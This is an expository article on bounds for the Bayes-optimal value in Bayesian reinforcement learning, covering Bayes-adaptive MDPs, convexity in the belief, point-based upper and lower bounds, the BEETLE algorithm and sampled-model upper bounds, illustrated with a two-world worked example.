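# Upper and lower bounds on Bayes-optimal value, and their use for exploration and conservative action

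## Choosing actions when the rules of the environment are unknown

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. An agent repeatedly takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. It usually starts without knowing the rules that determine the rewards and new situations. In the Bayesian version, the agent assigns a probability to each set of rules it considers possible and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Acting well then has an exact definition, which is to maximize expected reward over time under these probabilities, and that maximum is the Bayes-optimal value. Researchers can compute it only for small or specially structured problems, so they look for numbers that provably lie above and below it.

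In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto give the example of someone who has twenty flips to divide between two coins of unknown bias and wants as many heads as possible. Learning which coin is better is useful only insofar as it leads to more heads. The obvious choice is to flip the coin that has done better so far, but flipping the other might show that it is the better coin while there are still enough flips left to benefit.

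### Models, policies and returns

The standard description of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state-action pair, a probability distribution over the next state and the reward. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The letter μ stands for one such process, also called a model.

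A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value V(π, μ) is the expected return of policy π in model μ, and V∗(μ) is the highest value of any policy in that model.

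When the agent knows the model, finding V∗ is routine. The best value from a state s satisfies the Bellman equation,

V∗(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ],

where R is the expected reward, P the transition probability, and the sum runs over next states s′. The value of a state is the best available mix of reward now and discounted value later. A computer can solve the equation by working backwards from a distant final step, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

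In a simple example, an environment has one state and two actions. At every step, the safe action gives a reward of 0.5, while the risky action gives 1 if the world is good and 0 if it is bad. The discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that knows which world it is in always takes the risky action in the good world, for a value of 10, and the safe action in the bad world, for a value of 5. The choice is harder when the agent does not know which world it is in.

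### Beliefs and the Bayes-optimal value

A belief ξ is a probability distribution over models. After the agent takes action a in state s and sees reward r and next state s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

ξ′(μ) = ξ(μ) · μ(r, s′ | s, a) / Σ ξ(ν) · ν(r, s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all candidate models ν. Models that made the observation likely gain weight, and the others lose it. In the two-world example the belief is a single number p, the probability of the good world. One risky action moves p to 1 if it pays and to 0 if it does not. The safe action pays 0.5 in both worlds, so it leaves p where it was.

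The value of a policy under a belief is its average value over the models, and the Bayes-optimal value is the highest such average:

V(π, ξ) = Σ ξ(μ) V(π, μ),  V∗(ξ) = max over π of V(π, ξ).

The maximum is taken over history-dependent policies, which may use everything the agent has seen so far. An agent whose policy could not react to its observations would gain nothing from learning.

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal for the agent's belief ξ, but not necessarily for the true model. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (Dimitrakakis, 2011) states explicitly that it is the best policy on the assumption that the true model was drawn from ξ at the start. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out that, in the true model, it can never beat the policy of an agent that knew the model all along. It can match that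 policy, for instance when the belief was already certain and correct, but it usually does worse. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track, who does best to drive and brake a few times to find out how slippery the surface is, although this makes the first run slower.

The definition also takes the belief as given. With enough data, and under fairly mild assumptions, the belief concentrates on the true model if that model was among the candidates. Dimitrakakis (2010) warns in *Efficient Methods for Near-Optimal Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that the belief may never settle otherwise. The data must also distinguish between the models, and whether it does depends on the agent's actions. In the two-world example, an agent that always plays safe still has its original p after a million steps.

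### Treating the belief as part of the state

The definition of V∗(ξ) offers no obvious way to compute it, since the number of history-dependent policies is enormous. Bellman and Kalaba found the way in 1959. They redefined the state as a pair, made up of the physical state and what the agent currently knows. The agent cannot predict which model is true, but it can work out how likely each observation is under its belief, and Bayes' rule then fixes the next belief exactly. So the pairs (s, ξ), which the literature calls hyper-states, form an MDP of their own, and the agent knows all the rules of that one. This larger process is the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its Bellman equation is

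V∗(s, ξ) = max over a of [ R(s, a, ξ) + γ Σ P(r, s′ | s, a, ξ) V∗(s′, ξ′) ].

Here R and P are averages over the belief, the sum runs over the possible rewards and next states, and ξ′ is the belief updated after each reward and next state. Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2020) prove in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* that solving this equation gives the same value as maximising over history-dependent policies.

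The equation includes the benefit of an informative action in V∗(s′, ξ′), because an agent with a more precise belief chooses better afterwards. It therefore needs no separate term to reward exploration, and solving it would, in principle, give the optimal trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

Statisticians had worked on the closely related stopping problem, in which an experimenter pays for each observation and must decide when to stop observing and act. DeGroot's 1970 textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions* is the usual introduction. The name "Bayes-adaptive" for these processes goes back to Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning*, which studies computational procedures for them.

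### The two-world example solved

For two worlds the equation is short enough to solve by hand. There is only one physical state, so the belief p is the whole hyper-state, and from any starting p the agent can only ever reach p, 0 or 1. At the two ends it knows the world, so V∗(1) = 10 and V∗(0) = 5. In between,

V∗(p) = max { 0.5 + 0.9 V∗(p),  p(1 + 0.9 × 10) + (1 − p)(0 + 0.9 × 5) }.

The first option is the safe action. The agent learns nothing from it, so if it is the right choice now, it will be the right choice at every later step, and its value is 5. The second option is to try the risky action once and then choose the better action given the result. Its value is 4.5 + 5.5p, which exceeds 5 when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Above that threshold, trying the risky action is better.

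At p = 0.3 the Bayes-optimal value is 4.5 + 1.65 = 6.15. Other policies do worse:

| Policy | Good world | Bad world | Average at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always risky | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Safe once, then try | 9.5 | 4.55 | 6.035 |
| Try at once, then adapt | 10 | 4.5 | 6.15 |

Trying the risky action is worthwhile even though its expected reward is 0.3 and the safe action gives a certain 0.5. The agent gives up 0.2 on average in the first step, but with probability 0.3 it discovers the good world, where its later rewards are worth 9 instead of 4.5. This possibility adds 1.35 to the expected value, so the net benefit is 1.15. An agent that planned with only the average rewards would treat 0.3 as a fixed property of the risky action, always play safe, and miss this benefit.

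The table also shows that a policy that is optimal for the agent's belief can do worse than another policy in the actual world. At p = 0.3, the world is bad with probability 0.7, and in the bad world the Bayes-optimal policy earns 4.5 while the always-safe policy earns 5. At low p, the agent can instead lose reward by not experimenting. An agent with p = 0.05 correctly declines to experiment, but if the world is good, it collects 5 instead of 10 and never learns that it was.

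This example is a multi-armed bandit, a tractable class of problem in which the physical state never changes and only the agent's knowledge does. When the arms are independent, the agent can compute a Gittins index for each one and always pull the arm with the highest index. The index is the largest expected discounted reward per unit of expected discounted time that the arm can give if the agent may stop pulling it at any time. For the risky action, the index is 10p/(1 + 9p), or about 0.81 at p = 0.3. An action with an average reward of 0.3 is therefore worth trying over any safe action that gives up to about 0.81 per step. Duff and Barto tried to extend the method to general MDPs, but only as an approximation, because actions there also change the physical state.

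### Why exact solution fails elsewhere

In the two-world example, the agent knows which world it is in after one risky pull, but in most problems it learns gradually. If the agent does not know the probability that an action leaves the state unchanged, it might start with an estimate of 1/2, move to 2/3 after seeing the state remain unchanged once, and keep adjusting at every step without ever becoming certain. Each adjustment produces a new belief, and the agent has to plan for every belief it might reach.

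Dimitrakakis (2018), in *Complexity of stochastic branch and bound methods for belief tree search*, represents possible futures as a tree with the current hyper-state at its root and a branch for every combination of action, next state and reward. With two actions, two states and two possible rewards, each node has eight branches, so the tree has 8¹⁰ nodes, about a billion, ten steps ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, cutting the tree off at depth k can misjudge the value by as much as γᵏ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires a depth of 44, where a full tree has more than 10³⁹ nodes.

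A cleverer algorithm might avoid the full tree, but probably not in every case. *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) proves that deciding whether some policy reaches a given value within a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, even when the true model is one of a finite list and the agent has a prior over that list. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and almost all computer scientists expect such problems to need exponential time in the worst case. The proof uses a guessing game in which the agent can ask a limited number of questions and scores only by identifying the true model, so planning what to find out is enough to make the problem hard.

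Their application was managing the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird for which four experts had supplied rival models. With two population states and four models, a standard exact solver took 349 seconds to plan five steps ahead. A version that exploited the population state being observable took 107 seconds.

Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that the finite-horizon problem remains PSPACE-complete when the agent has no prior and instead maximises its reward in the worst candidate model. According to *Learning is planning* (2012), choosing an action within a small margin of the Bayes-optimal one at every step is still intractable, but an agent can often choose such actions efficiently if it is allowed to miss the margin on a limited number of steps.

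These are worst-case results, and some sizeable problems are manageable. Brunskill (2012), in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains*, treated the unknown model as a hidden state that never changes. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only signals about the state, and good software for POMDPs already existed. In a grid game with 3,840 possible arrangements of pits and a monster, a near-exact solution scored 0.656 on average, against 0.478 for a method that simply adds a bonus for uncertain actions.

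Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, tried to identify in advance which problems are easy. Their measure, the information horizon, is the number of steps after which the agent is sure to know the true model, whatever policy it follows. An agent that always plays safe never learns which world it is in, so the two-world example has an infinite information horizon and counts as maximally hard, although a few lines of algebra solve it. Arumugam and Singh concede that requiring this of every policy can be too strict. Approximation remains the usual approach. For example, de Vries (2026), in *Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combines neural networks with planning by random simulation.

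### What bounds are for

An approximate method produces a policy but does not necessarily show how far that policy falls short of optimal. Upper and lower bounds on the Bayes-optimal value can show this. A lower bound is easy to find, since the Bayes-optimal value is at least as high as the average return of any policy. An upper bound is harder to find because it must hold for every policy. If a policy earns L on average and no policy can average more than U, then that policy is within U − L of optimal, even when the optimal value is unknown.

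An agent can also use bounds to rule out actions. Suppose p is 0.95 in the two-world example. No reward exceeds 1, so no value exceeds 10, and an agent that takes the safe action first can get at most 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. Taking the risky action first has a value of 4.5 + 5.5 × 0.95, or about 9.73. The safe action is therefore suboptimal, and a search through the tree of beliefs can skip the whole subtree that follows it.

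Finally, an agent can act on a bound directly. It can take the action with the highest upper bound, which amounts to assuming the best about whatever it has not ruled out. Or it can follow the policy with the highest lower bound, which guarantees at least that much expected return under the agent's belief.

How well this works depends on how tight the bounds are. At p = 0.3, the crude upper bound of 10 is too loose to show that the risky action is better, because the safe action could still be worth as much as 9.5, while trying the risky one is worth 6.15. Tighter bounds can be computed from models sampled from the belief, using the fact that the Bayes-optimal value is a convex function of that belief.

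## Why the optimal value is a convex function of the belief

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as in the shape of a bowl. The Bayes-optimal value is a convex function of the belief. Straight lines beneath its graph give lower bounds on the value, and a straight line joining two points on the graph gives an upper bound between them.

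### The proof

Take one policy π and keep it fixed while the belief changes. The policy has some expected return V(π, μ) in each model, and that number does not depend on how likely the agent thinks the model is. Its value under a belief is the average Σ ξ(μ) V(π, μ), so the belief enters only through the weights. If ξ is a blend of two beliefs, with a share λ of ξ₁ and 1 − λ of ξ₂, the values blend in the same proportions:

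V(π, λξ₁ + (1 − λ)ξ₂) = λ V(π, ξ₁) + (1 − λ) V(π, ξ₂).

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the belief, even if the policy learns from what the agent sees. For example, "try the risky action once, then repeat it if it gave a reward and play safe if it did not" responds to observations, but its instructions do not depend on the initial value of p. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the same result for policies that run on a small machine whose memory changes with each observation. A computer can find the value of such a policy by solving a set of linear equations.

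Now let π be the best policy for the blended belief. It cannot beat the best policy for ξ₁ when the belief is ξ₁, or the best policy for ξ₂ when the belief is ξ₂. Therefore

V∗(λξ₁ + (1 − λ)ξ₂) = λ V(π, ξ₁) + (1 − λ) V(π, ξ₂) ≤ λ V∗(ξ₁) + (1 − λ) V∗(ξ₂),

which is the definition of convexity. An agent with the blended belief has to choose one policy for both cases, while an agent that knew which case it was in could choose a policy for each. More generally, the highest of any collection of linear functions is convex, so the result also holds if the agent may choose only from a restricted set of policies.

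### The curve for two worlds

In the two-world example, we can plot value against p, which runs from 0 to 1. Each policy in the earlier table is a straight line from its value in the bad world, at p = 0, to its value in the good world, at p = 1. The line for always playing safe is flat at 5. The line for always taking the risky action rises from 0 to 10, and the line for trying it once before adapting rises from 4.5 to 10.

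The Bayes-optimal value is the larger of 5 and 4.5 + 5.5p. It is flat up to p = 1/11, then rises in a straight line to 10 at p = 1. No policy's line goes above it. The line for always taking the risky action meets it only at p = 1. The line for playing safe once and then trying the risky action, 4.55 + 4.95p, touches it only at p = 1/11, where both equal 5.

The value line of a policy that is optimal at one belief touches the curve there and lies on or below it everywhere else. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, use the gap between line and curve to measure how much value is lost by planning with the wrong prior. An agent that starts from p = 0.05 always plays safe. If the good world comes up 30% of the time, the agent loses 6.15 − 5 = 1.15 on average compared with one that had the right prior. The gap is a convex function minus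 a linear one, so it is convex and is largest where one model is certain, which here is p = 1, where always playing safe loses 5.

If the agent knows the optimal value at two beliefs, the chord joining those two points gives an upper bound between them, because it lies on or above the curve. The longest chord runs from 5 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1 and has a height of 6.5 at p = 0.3, which is the full-information bound for this problem. If the agent also knows that V∗(0.5) = 7.25, the chord from p = 0 to p = 0.5 lowers the bound at p = 0.3 to 6.35. A chord starting at the bend would give exactly 6.15.

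A chord is an upper bound only between its endpoints. The line through the points at p = 0 and p = 0.5 reaches 9.5 when extended to p = 1, where the true value is 10.

### Why information cannot hurt on average

Suppose the agent can make a free observation before choosing its first action. Each result o leads to a new belief ξₒ. Bayes' rule divides by P(o), the overall probability of the result, and averaging the new beliefs over the possible results cancels that division:

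Σ P(o) ξₒ(μ) = Σ ξ(μ) P(o | μ) = ξ(μ).

The average belief after an observation equals the belief before it. For instance, an agent that puts the chance of some event at 1/2 might move to 2/3 if the event happens and to 1/3 if it does not, which average to 1/2. Dimitrakakis proves the same for the Dirichlet distribution, the usual belief about unknown transition probabilities, and shows that the belief can move less as observations accumulate.

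Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at the average point. Applied to the beliefs before and after the observation, it gives

Σ P(o) V∗(ξₒ) ≥ V∗(ξ).

The left side is the agent's expected value if it observes before acting, and the right side is its expected value without the observation. The difference is the value of the information, which is never negative.

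At p = 0.3, a free test that always identifies the world is worth 6.5 − 6.15 = 0.35. A test that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.165. It points to the good world with probability 0.34, which raises p to about 0.79, and to the bad world with probability 0.66, which lowers p to about 0.045 and makes the agent prefer to play safe. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth nothing. If it points to the bad world, p falls only to about 0.097, which is still above 1/11, so the agent tries the risky action whatever the result. On the graph, information has value only if the possible new beliefs do not all lie on one straight piece of the curve.

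Conversely, if free information never has negative expected value, the optimal value is convex in the belief, so the two properties are equivalent. Let ξ = λξ₁ + (1 − λ)ξ₂ be a mixture of any two beliefs. A signal that points to ξ₁ with probability λξ₁(μ)/ξ(μ) in each model μ, and to ξ₂ otherwise, moves an agent from ξ to ξ₁ with probability λ and to ξ₂ with probability 1 − λ. Since this signal can't have negative expected value, the optimal value at ξ is at most λ times the optimal value at ξ₁ plus 1 − λ times the optimal value at ξ₂, which is the definition of convexity.

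The guarantee holds on average under the agent's own belief. The 90% test sometimes points to the bad world when the world is good, and the agent then takes the safe action forever and earns 5 instead of 10. The guarantee also leaves out the expected reward lost by trying the risky action to get the observation. Because of this loss, an agent with p below 1/11 does better not to try it.

Hauskrecht applies the same reasoning to an agent that ignores all observations. Such an agent has to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance, so its best value is a lower bound on the optimum. In the two-world example, this value is the larger of 5 and 10p. At p = 0.5 it is 5, compared with 7.25 for an agent that sees its rewards. The bound has limited use as a general method because finding the best fixed sequence is NP-hard over a finite horizon, and no known method solves such problems efficiently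 in every case.

### Storing the curve as lines and points

A computer cannot store a separate value for each of the infinitely many beliefs, but when the number of remaining steps is finite, a finite set of linear functions describes the optimal value exactly. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved this for POMDPs in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* by showing that the optimal value is piecewise linear as well as convex. In a POMDP, the belief is over hidden states, and the hidden state can be an unknown model from a finite list.

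The proof works backwards from the last step. With no steps left, the value is 0 at every belief, which is a single linear function. Now suppose that the value with k steps left is the highest of finitely many linear functions. A plan for k + 1 steps consists of an action and, for each possible observation, a choice of one of those functions to follow afterwards. The plan's value is linear in the current belief because the Bellman equation multiplies by the probability of each observation, which cancels the division by that probability in Bayes' rule. There are finitely many such plans, so the value with k + 1 steps left is also the highest of finitely many linear functions.

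Each function is a list of numbers, one per hidden state, called an α-vector. The policies in the two-world table are α-vectors with two entries. A planner may need a very large number of these vectors. If a problem has A actions and O observations, N functions at one stage can produce A·Nᴼ at the next. With two actions and two observations, the count can grow from 1 to 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than two billion. Many of these functions are not the highest at any belief and can be dropped, but Hauskrecht notes that finding all the useful ones is also intractable.

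Over an infinite horizon, the optimal value is still convex but may have infinitely many linear pieces, just as infinitely many tangents trace out a smooth curve. The two-world curve has only two. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, showed that finitely many pieces are always enough to approximate the optimal value to within any chosen margin.

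In practice, planners store only some of the functions and use the highest value among them at each belief. This value is a lower bound because each function gives the value of an actual plan. Discarding a function can loosen the bound, but the bound remains valid. A function computed for one belief also improves the bound at nearby beliefs.

For the upper bound, planners store beliefs together with values that are known to be at least as high as the optimum. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, call the result a point-set bound. If the current belief is a weighted average of stored beliefs, the same weighted average of their values is an upper bound. There are usually many ways to choose the weights, and a linear program finds the choice that gives the lowest bound:

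minimise Σ λⱼ vⱼ, subject to Σ λⱼ ξⱼ = ξ, Σ λⱼ = 1 and λⱼ ≥ 0,

where vⱼ is the value stored for belief ξⱼ. The stored set has to include the corners, the beliefs that are certain of one state or model, because no average of other beliefs can reach them.

Solving a linear program for every belief in a long search is slow. Hauskrecht's cheaper alternative combines the corners with just one other stored belief at a time. Let C(ξ) be the bound from the corners alone. For each stored belief ξⱼ, the planner finds the largest share cⱼ of it that fits inside ξ, which is the smallest ratio ξ(μ)/ξⱼ(μ) over the models that ξⱼ considers possible. It then computes

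C(ξ) + cⱼ (vⱼ − C(ξⱼ))

and keeps the lowest result. Each stored belief cuts a V-shaped notch into the corner bound, and the row of notches explains the name "sawtooth". The work grows only in proportion to the number of stored beliefs times the number of states.

The sawtooth method takes less computation than the linear program but gives a looser bound. Suppose that in the two-world example the planner has stored V∗(0.05) = 5 and V∗(0.5) = 7.25, as well as the values at the two corners. At p = 0.3, the linear program interpolates between the two interior points and gives 6.25. The sawtooth method can use only one interior point at a time, and the better of the two gives about 6.32. The true value is 6.15.

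The tightness of the upper bound depends heavily on which beliefs are stored. A regular grid grows steeply with each refinement, and for 20 states, successive grids have 20, 210, 1,540, 8,855 and 42,504 points. Hauskrecht tested alternatives on a maze navigation problem with 20 states. Adding random beliefs hardly improved the bound, because most of them fell in the middle of the belief space, while the beliefs reachable in one step from a corner lay on its edges. Adding beliefs the agent reached in simulation worked much better, and 80 such points gave a tighter bound than the regular grid of 210.

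However, the tighter bounds did not lead to better behaviour, and simpler methods chose better actions in the same maze. Hauskrecht's explanation is that choosing an action depends on comparing values, and the jagged sawtooth function distorts those comparisons even when it is close to the true curve overall.

Search programs such as HSVI and SARSOP keep both kinds of bound, and the upper one usually takes more computation. In *Accelerating Point-Based Value Iteration via Active Sampling of Belief Points*, Zhou, Iquebal and Gel (2025) fit a statistical model to the upper bounds at a few informative beliefs and use it to predict the rest. On five standard problems, this removed 84.3% of the sawtooth calculations on average and cut computing time by 30% to 60% on the smaller problems, with the same final gap between the bounds. The fitted values converge to the true upper bound as the stored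 set grows, but until then they are estimates and, unlike a chord between valid upper bounds, are not guaranteed to be valid.

### BEETLE: sampling beliefs when the model is unknown

Smallwood and Sondik's result applies to problems with finitely many hidden states. An unknown transition probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so an α-vector would need infinitely many entries. A function α(θ) of the unknown probabilities θ replaces the vector, and the plan's value is the average of α(θ) over the belief. This average is still linear in the belief, but computing with α(θ) requires a compact way to represent it.

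Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006), in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these functions are polynomials. For example, suppose a machine pays 1 with unknown probability θ, and the agent plans to play it once, play again if it pays, and otherwise take a certain 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth

θ(1 + 0.9θ) + (1 − θ) × 0.45 = 0.45 + 0.55θ + 0.9θ².

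Each further step multiplies some terms by another unknown probability and adds a known reward, so the value of a longer plan is a polynomial of higher degree.

The BEETLE algorithm starts by simulating a default or random policy and collecting the states and beliefs it reaches. It then works backwards at these sampled points only. At each point, for every action and possible next state, it updates the belief and picks the stored polynomial with the highest value at the updated belief. It then keeps the best action and combines the polynomials chosen for that action into a new one.

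The number of terms in the polynomial would grow exponentially with the number of steps, so after each update BEETLE replaces the new polynomial with the closest combination of a fixed set of simpler functions. Poupart and colleagues take these functions from the sampled beliefs, since a Dirichlet density is also a product of powers of the unknown probabilities. Most of the remaining work is matrix arithmetic, which can be done in advance. While acting, the agent only has to count transitions and look up the best stored function, which took less than 0.3 seconds per action.

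In the experiments, BEETLE used 2,000 sampled beliefs. One test was a chain of five states in which the agent can move forward towards a large reward at the far end or return to the start for a small one. Each action has the opposite effect 20% of the time. The other test was a system that prompts people with cognitive disabilities through the steps of washing their hands. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 steps. "Mean model" is an agent that repeatedly plans as if its average estimates were certain.

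| Problem | Unknown parameters | Optimal with known model | BEETLE | Mean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 3,677 | 3,650 | 3,642 |
| Chain | 2 | 3,677 | 3,648 | 3,257 |
| Chain | 40 | 3,677 | 1,754 | 3,078 |
| Handwashing | 4 | 1,153 | 1,146 | 1,133 |
| Handwashing | 8 | 1,153 | 1,082 | 991 |
| Handwashing | 270 | 1,083 | 385 | 297 |

BEETLE came close to the optimum when few parameters were unknown. On the chain with two unknowns, where the agent has to explore, it clearly beat planning in the mean model. With 40 unknowns it did much worse than the simpler method, because 2,000 sampled beliefs cannot cover so many possibilities. A prior that strongly favoured the true model raised its score from 1,754 to 3,656, although the improvement was uneven, and a somewhat weaker prior gave only 2,034. An ordinary POMDP solver, applied after dividing the unknown probabilities into a grid,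 also worked well on the chain with one or two unknowns but ran out of memory on the largest version of each problem.

*Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis, 2013) contrasts BEETLE with methods that sample possible environments from the current belief and calculate values in each. BEETLE samples beliefs that the agent might hold later, so it plans for what the agent will learn. Before the simplification step, each polynomial is the value of an actual plan and gives a lower bound. The simplified version can be too high or too low, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. Dimitrakakis also notes that nobody had established conditions under which BEETLE finds the optimal policy. Poupart and Vlassis extended BEETLE to problems in which the physical state is also hidden.

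### Where the argument stops working

The proof assumes that the objective is an average over models, so it can fail if the agent's reward depends on the belief itself. Fehr, Buffet and colleagues, in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions*, give the example of a museum monitoring system that receives a reward for each visitor it locates with enough certainty. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the system is exactly 80% sure where a visitor is. A further observation might move it to 90% or 70% with equal probability. This information would lower its expected reward from 1 to 0.5. If the reward is itself a convex function of the belief, the optimal value stays convex and the usual methods still work.

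For other belief-dependent rewards, Fehr and colleagues use a limit on how fast the value can change as the belief changes. Knowing the value at one belief then bounds the value at other beliefs. These bounds widen with distance and form cones on the graph instead of lines and chords. They prove that such a limit exists for any finite horizon, provided the reward also changes at a limited rate. The limits they can guarantee are often much higher than necessary, which makes the bounds loose and the search slow.

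Convexity in the belief does not imply convexity in a model's transition probabilities. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 is waiting in a state that pays nothing. At each step it moves with probability θ to a state that pays 1 forever, which is worth 10. The agent has no choices to make, and the value of waiting is 9θ/(0.1 + 0.9θ). This is 0 at θ = 0 and 9 at θ = 1, so if it were convex in θ it would be at most 4.5 at θ = 0.5, but it is about 8.2.

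An agent that thinks θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, should expect (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. Its mean model, with θ = 0.5, has a higher value of about 8.2 because the agent in that model gets a new chance to move at every step, while in reality it will either move at once or never. In the two-world example at p = 0.3, the mean model's value is too low, at 5 compared with a Bayes-optimal value of 6.15. The optimal value of the mean model is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound in general. To get a valid bound, a planner has to calculate the values in the separate models and then average them.

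## Upper bounds from sampled models

Averaging the optimal values of the separate models gives an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal value, the full-information bound:

V∗(ξ) ≤ Σ ξ(μ) V∗(μ).

In the two-world example at p = 0.3, the upper bound is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, and the Bayes-optimal value is 6.15.

### Swapping the maximum and the average

Dimitrakakis (2009), in *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration*, derives the bound in three lines:

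V∗(ξ) = max over π of Σ ξ(μ) V(π, μ)

≤ Σ ξ(μ) [ max over π of V(π, μ) ]

= Σ ξ(μ) V∗(μ).

The agent has to choose one policy for all the models in the first line, but can choose a different policy for each model in the second, which can only raise the terms of the sum. The same argument holds for infinitely many models, with an integral in place of the sum. Dimitrakakis restates the inequality in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, but a misprint puts the belief ξ where the model μ should be. As printed, the upper bound equals the Bayes-optimal value.

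The swap also makes the calculation much easier. The maximum in the first line is over all history-dependent policies. Each maximum in the second line is for a single known model, so the agent has nothing to learn, and some memoryless policy (one that depends only on the current state and time) is optimal. Solving the ordinary Bellman equation gives such a policy.

The bound is exact if one policy is optimal in every model the agent considers possible. This is always true when the agent is certain of the model, but it can also be true under uncertainty. If the risky action gave a reward of 0.6 in the bad world instead of 0, it would be the better action in both worlds. Always taking it would then be worth 6 + 4p, which equals the full-information bound, even though the agent would not know which world it was in.

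### What the gap measures

The full-information bound is the expected value for an agent that is told the true model before its first action. In the two-world example, the Bayes-optimal agent does as well as this agent in the good world, but in the bad world it takes the risky action for one step and loses 0.5. At p = 0.3, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is the whole gap between the bound of 6.5 and the Bayes-optimal value of 6.15.

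A policy's regret is how far its value falls below that of the best policy for the true model. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a policy's average regret under the belief has two parts. The first is the gap between the full-information bound and the Bayes-optimal value, which no policy can avoid. The second is the policy's shortfall from the Bayes-optimal value. At p = 0.3, always playing safe has an average regret of 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, of which 0.35 is unavoidable and 1.15 is avoidable.

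*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) calls the unavoidable part the minimum Bayesian regret. This regret depends on the problem and the prior but not on the learning algorithm, so the paper interprets it as the difficulty caused by not knowing the environment.

In the two-world example, the bound is 5 + 5p, a straight line joining the two ends of the value curve. The gap between the bound and the curve is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at the bend in the curve, p = 1/11, where it is 5/11, or about 0.45. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with finitely many models and a finite horizon, the largest gap over all beliefs equals the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. The equality also holds in this example, where an agent that takes the safe action forever with probability 1/11,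 and otherwise tries the risky action and adapts, has an expected regret of 5/11 in either world.

The gap can be much larger when learning takes longer. Suppose there are 100 actions, of which one pays 1 at every step and the others pay 0, and the agent has no idea which one pays. Each possible model has an optimal value of 10, so the full-information bound is 10. The best the agent can do is to try the actions one by one until it finds the right one. With γ = 0.9, this is worth

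(10/100) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹⁹) ≈ 1.

The bound is valid but about ten times too high, because most of the reward it counts would come during the search.

### Estimating the bound by sampling

With two models, the average is easy to compute. But unknown transition probabilities can take infinitely many values, and the average is then an integral that usually has no closed form. The planner can estimate this integral by drawing N models from the belief, solving each one, and averaging their optimal values at the current state.

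*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013; first presented in 1999) describes the same procedure for the values of individual actions and calls it "naive sampling". It also explains that drawing a model is easy if the agent's beliefs about different state-action pairs start out independent. They then stay independent as evidence arrives, so the planner can draw the transition probabilities for each pair separately and combine them into a complete model. Dimitrakakis draws the transition probabilities from Dirichlet distributions and the probability of each yes-or-no reward from a Beta distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet.

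Suppose an action can either leave the state unchanged or move the agent to one other state. The agent started with a uniform prior and has seen the state stay unchanged in three out of four trials, so its estimate of the probability of staying is 4/6, or about 0.67. This probability varies across the sampled models with a standard deviation of about 0.18, whereas the mean model would use 0.67 every time.

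The planner can solve a sampled model with value iteration, which starts with a guess for the value of every state and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest possible error by γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, no true value exceeds 10, so 10 is a good starting guess for every state. A sweep never turns an overestimate into an underestimate, so the planner can stop at any point and still have an upper bound for that model. After 66 sweeps, the error is below 0.01.

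A sweep takes about A·S² multiplications for A actions and S states, which is 1,600 for four actions and 20 states. Solving 738 models with 66 sweeps each therefore takes about 78 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

### How many models are enough

The average of the sampled values is an estimate, and it may be too low to be an upper bound. With only ten models in the two-world example, there is a 38% chance of drawing at most two good worlds, which makes the estimate 6 or less, below the Bayes-optimal value.

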